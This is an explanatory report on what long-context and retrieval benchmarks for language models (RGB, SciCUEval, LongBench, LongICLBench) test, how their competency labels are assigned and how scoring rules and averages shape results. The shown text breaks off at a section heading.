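# What long-context and reading benchmarks for language models test: identification, integration and inference

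## What the benchmarks ask a model to do, and the three competencies

A long-context benchmark is a fixed set of questions about long texts, used to compare language models (programs trained on large amounts of text to continue a text piece by piece). Each item has a question, a context (the text the model receives with the question), a reference answer that the model does not see, and a rule for scoring the model's answer against the reference. The context may be a novel, a set of financial reports, a legal case, computer code or a collection of web pages. Averaging the scores over all items gives a percentage, which people often read as a measure of "long-context ability".

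The questions behind such a percentage can differ a good deal. *Is It Really Long Context if All You Need Is Retrieval?* (Goldman, Jacovi and colleagues, 2024) uses the Wikipedia article on New York City as an example. A single snippet gives the city's estimated population. To tell whether the mayor was elected before or after Hurricane Sandy, a reader has to compare dates from at least two snippets in different parts of the article. The text is equally long in both cases, so a benchmark that sorts questions only by length would treat the two as equivalent.

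### Tokens and context windows

Models read text in tokens, each of which may be a whole word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. *You don't need long context* (Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2026) uses a ratio of about 1.33 tokens per English word, which makes *The Great Gatsby* about 64,000 tokens and *War and Peace* about 753,000. The ratio depends on the tokenizer, which splits the text into tokens. According to Anthropic's documentation, a million tokens held about 750,000 words in its Claude models before Opus 4.7 and hold about 555,000 words with the current tokenizer. *War and Peace*, at roughly 566,000 words, would fit within a million of the older tokens but slightly exceed a million of the newer ones.

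The context window is the largest number of tokens that a model can process at once. *Thus Spake Long-Context Large Language Model* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, reports that the windows of openly available models grew from 2,000 tokens in April 2023 to 2 million by February 2024. In late 2026, a window of a million tokens is common among leading models. *Beyond Context Length* (Qin, Barker and colleagues, 2026) lists Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and the open model GLM-5.3 as supporting up to that length. Some models in current use stop at 200,000 or 256,000. The benchmarks exist because a model that can fit a text in its window may not use it well.

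### Needle tests and retrieval pipelines

The simplest test of a long context window is the needle-in-a-haystack test, in which the tester plants one sentence in a long unrelated text and asks the model to retrieve it. The developer Greg Kamradt published the best-known version, *Needle In A Haystack*, as a small program on GitHub in November 2023. In the procedure given on the *NIAH* page of the manual for LOOM-Scope, an evaluation toolkit, the tester places a random fact in the text, asks the model for it, and repeats this at many depths and text lengths. One needle, which appears in *LLM In-Context Recall is Prompt Dependent* (2024), is a sentence recommending a sandwich in Dolores Park as the best thing to do in San Francisco. A model might partly know that from its training, so the same paper also tries an invented town, and *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026) instead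 hides a passphrase of five random characters in old books. The basic test has become easy. *Kwai Summary Attention Technical Report* (2026), which describes a way of compressing what a model keeps of a long text, reports near-perfect retrieval at every depth and every length up to 128,000 tokens. Chroma, a company that works on search for AI applications, calls the test a simple lexical retrieval task, meaning that it largely comes down to matching words. Passing therefore shows little beyond the ability to find a sentence, though failing is still informative because a model can do nothing further with a sentence it cannot find.

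A retrieval pipeline keeps the context short by searching a large collection for a few promising passages and giving the model only those. This is usually called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, built such a pipeline to make their benchmark, RGB. For each question, they fetched ten web pages through Google's search interface, cut the pages into chunks of at most 300 tokens, and used a second model to select the thirty chunks that best matched the question. They then gave each model under test five documents per question. The search step therefore does part of the finding, and the model cannot recover a crucial passage that the search misses.

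Liu and colleagues cite studies that disagree on whether pipelines or full contexts give better answers. In a recent experiment, Belcak and colleagues stored each long text as a file, let the model open selected parts of it, and compared the results with those from putting the whole text in context. Across seven long-input benchmarks, using files changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +40 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.5, and by between +1 and +30.9 points for GPT 5.6 Sol. A model can evidently do well on these benchmarks without having the whole text in its context.

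### Four questions about one file

A competency is a kind of skill that a question requires, as judged by the people who label the question. *SciCUEval* (Yu, Tang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of scientific texts, tables and databases, distinguishes four: identification, integration, inference and absence detection. An invented file about two footbridges can illustrate all four.

- Document 1, council minutes, March 2019. (1a) The council approves the Harrow Street footbridge with a budget of £2.4 million. (1b) It also sets aside £310,000 for repairs to the Mill Lane footbridge, which Ruth Adeyemi designed.
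- Document 2, newspaper report, May 2021. (2a) The new Harrow Street footbridge opened to the public on 4 May 2021. (2b) It cost £2.9 million.
- Document 3, safety rule, June 2022. (3a) Any footbridge longer than 40 metres must close while the wind is above 80 km/h.
- Document 4, maintenance log, November 2022. (4a) The Harrow Street footbridge is 62 metres long and the Mill Lane footbridge 18 metres. (4b) At 3 p.m. on 14 November the wind stood at 95 km/h.

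| Competency | Question | Sentences the answer needs | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identification | What budget did the council approve for the Harrow Street footbridge? | 1a | £2.4 million |
| Integration | By how much did the Harrow Street footbridge exceed its budget? | 1a, 2b | £0.5 million |
| Inference | Which footbridge had to close at 3 p.m. on 14 November 2022? | 3a, 4a, 4b | Harrow Street |
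| Absence detection | Who designed the Harrow Street footbridge? | none | The file does not say |

Identification means finding the relevant statement and telling it apart from similar, irrelevant ones. The sentences needed to answer a question are the evidence, and everything else in the context is a distractor. Sentences 1b and 2b are troublesome distractors for the first question because 1b also gives a sum of money for a footbridge, and 2b gives a different sum for the right footbridge. Chen and colleagues call this ability noise robustness and test it with the same kind of distractor, such as reports on the 2021 Nobel Prize in Literature alongside a question about the 2022 prize.

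Integration means combining statements from two or more places into one answer. For example, the reader needs both 1a and 2b to work out the overrun. Inference means drawing a conclusion that follows from the context but doesn't appear in it. For example, the reader has to apply the rule to a length and a wind speed to conclude that a bridge had to close on 14 November, because the file doesn't state this.

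The line between integration and inference is not sharp. A strict labeller could classify the second question as inference, because subtracting one sum from another gives a figure that the file does not state. Some integration questions in RGB require only two separate facts, such as the winners of the men's and women's singles at the same tennis tournament. Qin and colleagues give the example of asking which of two films came out first, which requires two independent lookups and then a comparison. Labellers could reasonably disagree about whether that is integration or inference.

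Absence detection means recognising that the context does not contain the answer, and saying so. A careless reader of the file might name Ruth Adeyemi, who designed the other bridge. Tests of this kind are older than today's models. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) reports that SQuAD 2.0, the second version of the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, added over 50,000 unanswerable questions written to resemble answerable ones. An absence-detection score is meaningful only alongside the other scores, because a model could get full marks by refusing every question.

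Combining 1a with 2b requires finding both, so every integration question contains at least two identification tasks. Inference also requires identification and often, but not always, integration. For example, 2a alone is enough to infer whether the public could cross the Harrow Street footbridge in 2020. These dependencies make wrong answers hard to interpret, and the benchmark gives all three of the following answers a zero. A model that puts the overrun at £2.59 million has subtracted correctly but mistaken the Mill Lane sum for the budget, which is a failure of identification. A model that answers £0.6 million has probably found both figures and made an arithmetic error. A model that answers £2.9 million may have overlooked 1a, or found it but failed to use it.

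Small weaknesses in identification also compound when a question depends on several statements. If a model finds any given statement 90% of the time, independently of the others, and combines what it finds without error, it will correctly answer 81% of questions that need two statements and 73% of questions that need three. Someone looking only at the scores might conclude that the model is poor at integration, when its only weakness is identification.

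RGB offers some evidence that this happens in practice. Chen and colleagues sorted the integration errors that ChatGLM2-6B, a small model from 2023, made on questions without added distractor documents. Of these errors, 38% resembled those on the simple finding task, which requires no integration. In another 28% the model gave the answer to one half of the question for both halves, in 28% it ignored one half, and in 6% it matched documents to the wrong half. The proportions may well be different for current models.

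One remedy is to ask for the evidence as well as the answer. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) uses an adapted needle test, with one or two needles in up to a million characters of text, that requires the model to cite the needles supporting its answer. The citations help to distinguish a model that never found the needle from one that found it but drew the wrong conclusion, which is impossible when only the final answer is scored.

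### How answers become scores

The scoring rule also adds some uncertainty. The strictest common rule is exact match. In *SQuAD* (2016), the paper on the first version of the Stanford dataset, an answer counts only if it is identical to one of the reference answers, apart from punctuation and articles. Chen and colleagues use the same term for a looser rule, under which an answer counts if it contains the reference anywhere. "It went over by £0.5 million" is correct under the looser rule but not under the one in *SQuAD*.

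Token-level F1 gives partial credit. It treats the answer and the reference as unordered bags of words (the "tokens" here are in effect words) and counts the overlap. Precision is the share of the answer's words that occur in the reference, recall is the share of the reference's words that occur in the answer, and

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Suppose the question is when the Harrow Street footbridge opened, and the reference answer is "4 May 2021". If a model answers "It opened in May 2021", two of its five words are in the reference, so precision is 0.4. The answer contains two of the reference's three words, so recall is 0.67, and F1 is 0.5. If another model answers "4 May 2022", precision and recall are both 0.67, so this false answer gets a higher F1 (0.67) than the true but less precise one. When a question has several reference answers, SQuAD uses the best match,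 then averages the scores over all questions. Humans scored 86.8% by F1 and 77.0% by exact match on the SQuAD test set, and the gap arose mostly because some people included non-essential phrases that others left out.

Many benchmarks score summaries with ROUGE, a family of measures that, like F1, count overlap with a reference text. ROUGE-L, a common variant, uses the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. Because these measures reward similar wording, a good summary that uses different words can score badly.

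Liu and colleagues describe the scoring of free answers as a persistent weak point of long-context evaluation, and report that some benchmarks use multiple choice to avoid it. Multiple choice is trivial to score, but with four options, blind guessing yields 25%. Other benchmarks use a second language model to judge whether an answer is right. The scoring method can change results a great deal. In RGB, models are instructed to reply with a fixed sentence when the documents do not contain the answer. By exact match, ChatGPT refused correctly on 25% of the English questions and 5% of the Chinese ones. When the researchers had a model judge the same replies for any sign of refusal, the figures were 45% and 43%. Qin and colleagues draw their questions from 17 existing sources and use exact match, F1 or a model judge depending on the task, so even an average within one benchmark can mix several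 scoring rules.

A score of 60% on a long-context benchmark does not by itself show how well a model can find, combine and draw conclusions from what it reads. To make scores easier to interpret, Yu and colleagues label whole benchmarks with the competencies they test, while Qin and colleagues measure, for each question, how much of the text is evidence, how widely that evidence is spread and how many dependent steps lead from it to the answer.

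## The published comparison by competency, and where its labels come from

When Yu and colleagues introduced SciCUEval in May 2025, they compared it in a table with six earlier benchmarks by the competencies each one tests. LongBench (2023) and LongBench v2 (2024) are collections of questions about long texts. In LongICLBench (2024), a model reads a long list of worked examples of a classification task, then has to classify a new case. RGB is the retrieval benchmark by Chen and colleagues. ChemLit-QA and CHEMRAG-BENCH (both 2025) consist of chemistry questions.

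| Benchmark | Questions | Identification | Integration | Inference | Absence detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongICLBench | 2,618 | yes | | | |
| LongBench | 4,750 | yes | yes | | |
| LongBench v2 | 503 | yes | yes | yes | |
| RGB | 1,000 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| ChemLit-QA | 1,054 | yes | | yes | yes |
| CHEMRAG-BENCH | 1,932 | yes | | yes | |
| SciCUEval | 11,343 | yes | yes | yes | yes |

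Yu and colleagues do not explain how they assigned these labels. They give the number of questions in each benchmark, but not how many need each competency, so the inference label for LongBench v2 could apply to twenty of its 503 questions or to all of them. The labels are best read as the researchers' own judgement of what each benchmark is about, and that judgement is not entirely consistent. In the text, they describe both LongBench and LongBench v2 as benchmarks of long-context understanding and reasoning, but in the table they give only LongBench v2 the inference label.

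All seven benchmarks have the identification label, so it doesn't distinguish between them. The two chemistry benchmarks have the inference label but not the integration label. CHEMRAG-BENCH is a special case because it has no fixed contexts. A retrieval pipeline fetches passages for each question from a large shared collection, so the same question might need one passage with one search system and three with another.

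A careful reader can establish by inspection that a benchmark contains questions of a certain kind, which is useful for choosing a test. For example, if the labels are right, a LongBench score is little evidence of whether a model admits that a file lacks the answer. But inspection can't show how much of the score depends on a competency, or how a model reaches its answers. A question that seems to require integration may need only one passage, if that passage states both facts, or no passage, if the model learned the answer in training. Labels would be more informative if two people independently labeled individual questions and reported how often they agreed.

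### How RGB tests four abilities

Yu and colleagues write that the ability definitions in RGB inspired their four competencies. RGB is also the easiest of the earlier benchmarks to check, because its creators sorted the questions by ability themselves. They built a separate set of test cases for each ability: noise robustness, negative rejection, information integration and counterfactual robustness.

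| Testbed | Questions | What the five documents contain | Correct response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise robustness | 600 | The answer in at least one document, with up to four distractors | The answer |
| Negative rejection | The same 600 | Distractors only | A fixed sentence of refusal |
| Information integration | 200 | Parts of the answer in different documents, with up to two distractors | All parts of the answer |
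| Counterfactual robustness | 200 | A false answer inserted by the researchers | A fixed warning about factual errors, then the true answer |

Half of the questions in each testbed are in English and half in Chinese. Chen and colleagues collected recent news articles and had ChatGPT produce an event, a question and an answer from each. They used recent news so that the models would be unlikely to know the answers from training. They checked the answers by hand and dropped questions whose answers were hard to find with a search engine. They then retrieved text for each question and divided it into positive documents, which contain the answer, and negative documents, which are on a related subject but do not contain it. This let them use the same question to test noise robustness, by varying the mix of positive and negative documents, and negative rejection, by supplying only negative documents.

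To test information integration, questions were expanded or rewritten so that the answer had several parts. For instance, "Who won the MVP of Super Bowl 2023?" became a question about the most valuable players of both the 2022 and 2023 games. The model has to find two names, usually in different documents, and report both.

For the counterfactual testbed, the researchers wanted questions that a model could already answer, so they had ChatGPT generate both the questions and the answers, such as who won the 2021 Nobel Prize in Literature (Abdulrazak Gurnah). They verified the answers, retrieved documents about them, and replaced the true answer in those documents with a false one. In one example, they changed the host of the 2004 Olympic Games from Athens to New York. The instructions warn the model that the documents may contain errors, and tell it to point out any it finds and give the correct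 answer.

The researchers score noise robustness and integration with their looser form of exact match. For refusals and warnings about errors, they report both how often the model gives the prescribed sentence and how often ChatGPT judges that the reply means the same thing.

### What the 2023 models got right and wrong

Chen and colleagues tested six models, all now obsolete. The scores are mainly of historical interest, but the models' errors help show what the testbeds measure.

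Without distractors, ChatGPT answered 96.33% of the English noise-robustness questions correctly. With four distractors among the five documents, a noise ratio of 0.8, it answered 76.00%. ChatGLM2-6B, a much smaller model, fell from 91.33% to 57.33%. Most of ChatGPT's decline came with the fourth distractor, since it still scored 90.00% with three. But each added distractor also replaces a document that contains the answer, so a model given four distractors has only one document in which to find it. The decline therefore reflects both misleading text and fewer copies of the answer, and the test can't separate the two effects.

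The researchers traced the errors to three main causes, with examples from ChatGLM2-6B:

- **Distance.** A document named the 2022 Qatar Open at the start and only later mentioned whom the tennis player Iga Swiatek beat in the final. The model instead gave the name of her opponent in the final of another tournament.
- **Speculation.** When asked for the name of Apple's headset, the model answered "Apple Reality Pro", a name from predictions published before the launch, although another document gave the real name, Vision Pro.
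- **Similar concepts.** When asked for Tesla's revenue in the first quarter of 2022, the model gave the revenue from cars alone, $16.86 billion, instead of the total of $18.76 billion.

All three are failures of identification as SciCUEval defines it, because the model picked a statement that resembled the right one.

ChatGPT had the highest negative rejection score of the six models in English, at 45% even by the judge's more generous count. ChatGLM2-6B, for example, read a document about the 2018 Winter Olympics and said Germany won the most medals at the 2022 Games, instead of declining to answer.

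On integration without distractors, the best score was 60% in English, by Vicuna-7B, and 67% in Chinese, by Qwen-7B-Chat. With two distractors, the best scores fell to 43% and 55%. Each score comes from only 100 questions, so a score of 60% has a standard error of about five percentage points, and Vicuna's lead over ChatGPT (55%) could easily be due to chance. The gap between integration scores and single-fact scores is much larger. Chen and colleagues found that two distractors significantly lowered integration scores, while single-fact scores fell significantly only with four. They suspect that the evidence for one half of a question acts as a distractor for the other half.

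Chen and colleagues describe three types of error specific to integration: merging, ignoring and misalignment. ChatGLM2-6B made a merging error when it placed both France and Germany in Group D of the 2022 World Cup, although Germany was in Group E. It made an ignoring error when it named the most valuable player of the 2022 Super Bowl but not of the 2023 one, and a misalignment error when it gave *CODA* as the Best Picture winner for 2023 instead of 2022. The questions ask only for two facts side by side, so none of these errors is a failure to draw a conclusion from the text.

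The counterfactual results were poor. ChatGPT answered 89% of the 100 English questions correctly without documents but only 9% with the altered documents. By the judge's count, it identified the false information in seven cases. It gave the right answer in four of those seven, reported as 57.14%.

More recent results suggest that some of these weaknesses have faded. Amamou, Gagnon and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Retrieval-Augmented Generation Based on Knowledge Graph*, ran RGB on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. With the original set-up, it scored 82% on integration without distractors and 80% with two, and its accuracy on single-fact questions did not fall with added distractors. It also detected 77% of the planted errors. Rejection remained difficult, with a rate below 50% in both the original set-up and four variants that first convert the documents into a network of linked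 facts.

The low rejection rates are hard to interpret, however, because the news in RGB is now old. A model trained after early 2022 may well have learned that Norway won the most medals at that year's Winter Olympics. If it says so when the documents don't contain the answer, its answer is correct but fails the rejection test. Tan, Jiao and colleagues (2025), in *PRGB Benchmark*, make the more general point that newer models learn facts that were too obscure for earlier models. They also object to instructions that prescribe a refusal sentence, since these favour models that are good at following instructions. Scores from different years may also not be strictly comparable, because in March 2024 the RGB team released a refined version with some documents removed or added and some inaccurate answers corrected.

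### Does RGB test inference?

Three of the four abilities in RGB have a clear counterpart in SciCUEval. Noise robustness corresponds to identification, negative rejection to absence detection, and information integration to integration. The fourth, counterfactual robustness, may be why Yu and colleagues credit RGB with testing inference, though they do not state this reason. They define context-aware inference as logical inference based on the context, including deducing knowledge that the context only implies.

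The counterfactual testbed doesn't fit that definition. To reject the claim that New York hosted the 2004 Olympics, a model must already know that Athens did, because nothing in the altered documents leads to that conclusion. A person who reasoned flawlessly but knew nothing about the Olympics would answer "New York". The footbridge file from the previous section can support an inference question about which bridge had to close, even though the bridges are invented, but it can't support a counterfactual question, because nobody has outside knowledge of those bridges with which to catch an error. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that detecting false documents conflicts with the usual assumption behind retrieval, which is that the model lacks the knowledge and relies on the documents for it.

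Some of the ordinary questions involve small inferences, such as working out that a final mentioned late in a document belongs to the tournament named at its start. Comparing a document with known facts could also be considered a kind of reasoning. The label could perhaps be defended on these grounds, but almost any reading test would then qualify, and it would be difficult to explain why LongBench doesn't have the label too.

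Other researchers describe RGB without mentioning inference. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), a survey of retrieval methods, classifies it as a test of robustness, covering noise, integration and hallucination (the production of false statements). Tan and colleagues consider RGB's categories too coarse and built a more detailed successor, PRGB, which tests reasoning separately from filtering and combination. Unlike filtering and combination questions, reasoning questions can't be answered directly from the documents. In one example, the documents give the fee for borrowing books at Ivy League schools and the question asks about Harvard, so the model must know that Harvard belongs to the Ivy League. This outside knowledge helps the model apply the document, whereas in RGB's counterfactual testbed the model uses outside knowledge to contradict the document.

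When a document contradicts what a model remembers, PRGB rewards answering from the document, while RGB's counterfactual testbed rewards answering from memory. In PRGB, Tan and colleagues replace the crucial value in a document with a placeholder, then fill it with different values of the same type, such as different dates or countries. They use three values per question in their main experiments and average the results. The correct answer is always the value in the document, even if it is false. The two benchmarks give different instructions, so a capable model could in principle do well on both, but their conflicting demands are a good reason to treat detecting false documents as a separate skill from inference. On the English half of PRGB, Gemini 2.5 Pro, a leading model when the benchmark came out, scored 95% on filtering, 85% on combination and 76% on reasoning.

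RGB's texts are also much shorter than those in the long-context benchmarks. Five of its chunks of web text total at most 1,500 tokens, or roughly 1,100 words, while *War and Peace* is about 500 times as long. RGB therefore tests careful reading under distraction, and a model could do very well on it but lose track of the evidence in a novel. The table by Yu and colleagues doesn't show this difference, because it has a column for whether a benchmark supplies contexts but none for their length.

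### How SciCUEval's own questions get their labels

SciCUEval's own competency labels are more reliable, because Yu and colleagues chose a competency for each question before writing it. They started from ten collections of scientific data in biology, chemistry, physics, biomedicine and materials science. Two contain research texts, and four contain tables, such as nuclear data from the International Atomic Energy Agency and chemical properties from the PubChem database. The other four are knowledge graphs, which store facts as links between two items, such as a drug and the disease it treats.

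The researchers first sampled a passage, some table rows or some links from a collection. They then gave this material to a language model with instructions to write a question and an answer, using a different set of instructions for each competency:

- **Identification.** The model writes a question whose answer has to be found among irrelevant entries, such as the standard chemical identifier of the compound with a given catalogue number.
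- **Absence detection.** The model takes an identification question and deletes the relevant entry from the context, so that the correct response becomes a refusal.
- **Integration.** For tables, the model writes a question that compares a numerical property across several entries, such as which of four isotopes has the largest energy.
- **Inference.** For research papers, the model treats the background, methods and results as one part and the conclusions as another. It then writes a difficult multiple-choice question that asks the reader to infer something in the second part from the first.

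The researchers then added distractors to the context of each question. They used a program called Sentence-BERT to convert each entry in a collection into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that entries with similar meanings have similar lists. The distractors were the entries whose embeddings were closest to that of the evidence, with five for texts and between 200 and 300 for tables and knowledge graphs. These are harder to dismiss than random distractors. A question about one compound, for instance, might come with data on a couple of hundred similar compounds.

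A language model such as GPT-4o first judged whether each answer could be extracted or logically deduced from the relevant context. Because either was sufficient, this check could catch unsupported answers but could not tell an identification question from an inference question. Five researchers with doctoral-level training then reviewed the questions for clarity, factual support, and whether each one tested the intended competency. According to the paper, 90.83% of the questions met all three criteria, and only those were accepted.

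This is more review than the labels of the other benchmarks in the table received, but some of the details raise doubts. The five reviewers checked about 11,000 questions in a week, or about one a minute each in a 40-hour week. A minute is probably enough to check a value in a table, but not much time to judge a difficult inference from a research paper. The reviewers received $30 per 100 questions and $3,300 in total, which corresponds to one review per question, so agreement between reviewers could not be measured. It is also unclear what happened to the rejected questions. If the final 11,343 questions were the 90.83% that passed, the reviewers must have examined about 12,500, but they were paid for only 11,000.

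The labels for SciCUEval come with question counts, unlike those for the earlier benchmarks. Its ten collections together contain 4,104 identification questions (36%), 3,011 integration questions (27%), 2,154 inference questions (19%) and 2,074 absence-detection questions (18%). An average over all questions therefore gives identification almost twice as much weight as inference.

The counts depend on how consistently questions are sorted into competencies, and the paper's sample questions suggest that the sorting varies with the type of data. One inference question about a knowledge graph is how two biological terms are related. The graph lists the first term as a kind of a third, and the third as a kind of the second. The reader has to conclude that the first is a kind of the second, which is not in the graph, so the question fits the definition of inference well. However, one inference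 question about a table is which of four statements about two materials is correct. The answer is that one material has a much larger volume and a higher density than the other, which a model can find by looking up two rows and comparing the numbers. Yu and colleagues label the isotope question as integration, although it requires the same operation on four rows.

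## What LongBench, LongICLBench and LongBench v2 ask, task by task

In their comparison, Yu and colleagues give LongICLBench one competency label, LongBench two and LongBench v2 three. Each label covers a whole benchmark, but all three are collections of tasks, some of which have little in common. The task descriptions show which tasks fit the labels.

### LongBench

*LongBench* (Bai, Lv and colleagues, 2023) combines 21 datasets into a benchmark of 4,750 items in English, Chinese and several programming languages. Six of the datasets come directly from earlier research, ten are adapted and five are new. The English contexts average 6,711 words, or about 9,000 tokens, so a million-token window could hold more than a hundred of them. The Chinese contexts average 13,386 characters.

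LongBench sorts its datasets into six categories by type of task, such as summarisation or code completion, but not by competency. The last column below is this report's judgement of the competencies involved, based on LongBench's descriptions of the tasks.

| Datasets | Average length | Scoring rule | What the answer mainly needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| NarrativeQA (stories) | 18,409 words | F1 | Varies by question |
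| Qasper (research papers) | 3,619 words | F1 | Identification, some absence detection |
| MultiFieldQA (mixed documents) | 4,559 words; 6,701 characters | F1 | Identification, some integration |
| HotpotQA, 2WikiMultihopQA, MuSiQue (Wikipedia) | 9,151, 4,887 and 11,214 words | F1 | Integration |
| DuReader (web search) | 15,768 characters | ROUGE-L | Identification or integration |
| GovReport, QMSum, MultiNews, VCSUM (summaries) | 2,113 to 10,614 words; 15,380 characters | ROUGE-L | Integration, usually across the whole text |
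| TREC, LSHT (classification from examples) | 5,177 words; 22,337 characters | Accuracy | Identification, though this is disputed |
| TriviaQA, SAMSum (other tasks with examples) | 8,209 and 6,258 words | F1; ROUGE-L | Little from the long part of the text |
| PassageRetrieval | 9,289 words; 6,745 characters | Exact match | Identification |
| PassageCount | 11,141 words | Exact match | Integration across the whole text |
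| LCC, RepoBench-P (code) | 1,235 and 4,206 words | Edit similarity | Prediction of the next line |

Most questions in Qasper and MultiFieldQA are about single facts. Under Qasper's instructions, the model must answer a question about a scientific article with one phrase or sentence, or write "unanswerable" if the article does not contain the answer. LongBench therefore includes some absence detection, although Yu and colleagues don't call it that. The amount is small, since only 200 of LongBench's 4,750 items come from Qasper and many of those presumably have answers.

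For MultiFieldQA, three doctoral students wrote one question about each of several hundred legal documents, government reports, encyclopedia articles and other texts. The guidelines give the time of an event and a person's date of birth as examples of what to ask about. Some questions should also require summarising, such as which people an article mainly describes, and others should link several facts. Even this one dataset therefore mixes competencies that its single F1 score doesn't separate.

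Questions in HotpotQA, 2WikiMultihopQA and MuSiQue require the reader to combine facts. HotpotQA questions connect two paragraphs, MuSiQue questions take up to four steps, and 2WikiMultihopQA questions take up to five. In many such questions, the reader needs one fact to know where to look for the next. An equivalent question about the footbridge file would be "When did the 62-metre footbridge open?" The reader learns from sentence 4a that this is the Harrow Street footbridge, then finds the date in 2a. Since the file states the date, the question counts as integration, although a labeller could reasonably call the chain of steps inference.

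To make the contexts long, Bai and colleagues took the complete Wikipedia passages that contain the evidence, added distractor passages up to a maximum length, and shuffled them all. The added text makes the evidence harder to find but doesn't change the number of facts to combine.

GPT-3.5-Turbo-16k, the best of the eight models tested on LongBench, had an F1 of 52.3% on the English half of MultiFieldQA, 51.6% on HotpotQA, 37.7% on 2WikiMultihopQA and 26.9% on MuSiQue. These scores don't establish that integration is harder than identification, because HotpotQA was about as easy as MultiFieldQA and the datasets also differ in length, subject and style of question. Models could also answer a fair share of the Wikipedia questions without the context.

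### Tasks that need the whole text, or hardly any of it

Summaries need material from most of the text. In GovReport, the model writes a one-page summary of a report by a US government agency. QMSum is narrower, because each item is a query about a meeting and the answer may lie in one part of the transcript. The scores are a weak measure of either skill. Averages on the four summary tasks ranged only from 15.2% to 24.8% across the eight models, and Bai and colleagues suspect that ROUGE-L is not sensitive enough to separate strong models from weak ones.

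PassageCount tests more directly whether a model uses the whole text. The model receives between 17 and 50 Wikipedia passages, some of them repeats, and must count the different ones. Overlooking a single passage can make the answer wrong. The best score was 6.5%, which Bai and colleagues describe as almost random, so in 2023 the task could not be used to distinguish between models either. *LongBench Pro* (2026), a successor to LongBench, has 1,500 items of 8,000 to 256,000 tokens, labelled by how much of the context they require.

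At the other extreme, the TriviaQA items need almost none of the long text. Each question comes with the passage that contains its answer, and the rest of the context is 2 to 24 worked examples, each a passage with its own question and answer. The examples show what an answer should look like, but a model could ignore them and still be right. Llama2-7B-chat-4k scored 77.8% on TriviaQA, compared with 25.4% on HotpotQA, even though most of the TriviaQA contexts were too long for its window and had to have their middles cut out.

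The two code datasets supply 1,000 items, more than a fifth of the benchmark. In LCC, the model reads part of a program and writes the next line. Edit similarity scores that line by how few single-character changes would turn it into the real one. LCC's contexts average only 1,235 words. Predicting a line of code doesn't fit any of the four competencies well, but RepoBench-P is closer to identification, because the model has to find the relevant code among snippets from other files before it can continue the program.

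### What the LongBench average hides

The overall LongBench score is the mean of the six category averages. ChatGLM2-6B-32k, a small model with a window of 32,000 tokens, scored 41.4% overall, and Vicuna-v1.5-7B-16k scored 30.5%. About seven of the eleven points between them come from the artificial tasks, where they averaged 47.7% and 5.3%. That gap comes from PassageRetrieval, in which the model reads 30 passages and a summary of one of them, and has to name the passage that the summary describes. ChatGLM2-6B-32k got 77.0% of the English items right and Vicuna 4.5%. Vicuna was ahead on the tasks with worked examples, by 56.8% to 51.3%. Most of ChatGLM2-6B-32k's overall lead therefore came from one identification task, so the overall scores might overstate how much better it was at reading long texts in general.

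Bai and colleagues write that models tend to score either high or near zero on the artificial tasks, so these tasks can dominate the ranking. They therefore advise against using an average over all tasks to measure a model's long-context ability, although their results table includes an overall column.

Averages can also hide opposite effects of length. LongBench-E, a second version of the benchmark built from 13 of its datasets, has similar numbers of items under 4,000 words, between 4,000 and 8,000, and above 8,000. The average for GPT-3.5-Turbo-16k fell from 51.5% in the shortest group to 42.4% in the longest. Its score fell from 49.8% to 23.6% on 2WikiMultihopQA but rose from 57.7% to 75.3% on TREC, where the model learns from examples how to classify questions. Seven of the eight models did better on TREC with the longest contexts than with the shortest. Longer contexts mainly add distractors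 in 2WikiMultihopQA, but in TREC they add examples to learn from.

### LongICLBench

*LongICLBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) consists entirely of tasks like TREC. It tests in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from labelled examples in its context, without further training. Each round of examples contains one for every label. The models received between one and five rounds and were tested on 500 new cases per dataset.

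| Dataset | What the model predicts | Labels | Context in tokens | GPT-4-turbo, one round | GPT-4-turbo, five rounds | Best specialised model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoEmotions | The emotion in an online comment | 28 | 800–4,000 | 36.5% | 32.0% | 58.9% |
| BANKING77 | What a bank customer wants | 77 | 2,000–14,000 | 73.5% | 84.4% | 94.4% |
| TacRED | How two things in a sentence are related | 41 | 4,000–18,000 | 74.4% | 84.2% | 76.8% |
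| Few-NERD | Names in a text and their types | 66 | 5,000–24,000 | 53.4% | 56.8% | 70.9% |
| DialogRE | How people or things in a dialogue are related | 36 | 8,000–32,000 | 42.9% | 57.7% | 77.1% |
| Discovery | The word that connects two sentences | 174 | 10,000–50,000 | 1.5% | 0.5% | 87.4% |

The scores for TacRED, Few-NERD and DialogRE are F1, and the others are accuracy. More examples usually helped GPT-4-turbo, but did not help every model. On BANKING77, Claude 3 Opus fell from 60.0% with one round to 26.0% with five, while LLaMA-2-7B-32K rose from 30.2% to 77.2%.

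Some of the 15 models scored zero on every round of at least one dataset, and LLaMA-2-7B-LongLora and Mamba-2.8B did so on all six. Random guessing among the 28 emotions in GoEmotions would get about 18 of 500 cases right. A zero on GoEmotions probably means that the model didn't produce valid labels, and is little evidence of how well it read the examples.

Every model scored poorly on Discovery. Gemini 1.5 Pro did best, with 14.0% after one round, but it fell to 2.8% after five. No other model exceeded 3%, and random guessing among the 174 labels would be right about 0.6% of the time. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that models struggle to process long, context-rich texts.

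Length is unlikely to be the main reason, however. With about 10,000 tokens of examples, GPT-4-turbo scored 79.5% on TacRED but only 1.5% on Discovery. Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models*, also tested Discovery with shorter prompts and found near-zero performance at every length. Accuracy fell when they increased the number of examples from five to ten.

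A more plausible explanation is that the task is hard to learn from so few examples. Several connecting words may fit between the same two sentences, and a model can't learn much from one to five examples per word about when writers prefer one over another. The specialised model that reached 87.4% was trained for the task, and the full dataset has at least 10,000 examples per word. The Discovery result is therefore weak evidence about long-context ability.

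### Copying from similar examples or learning from all of them

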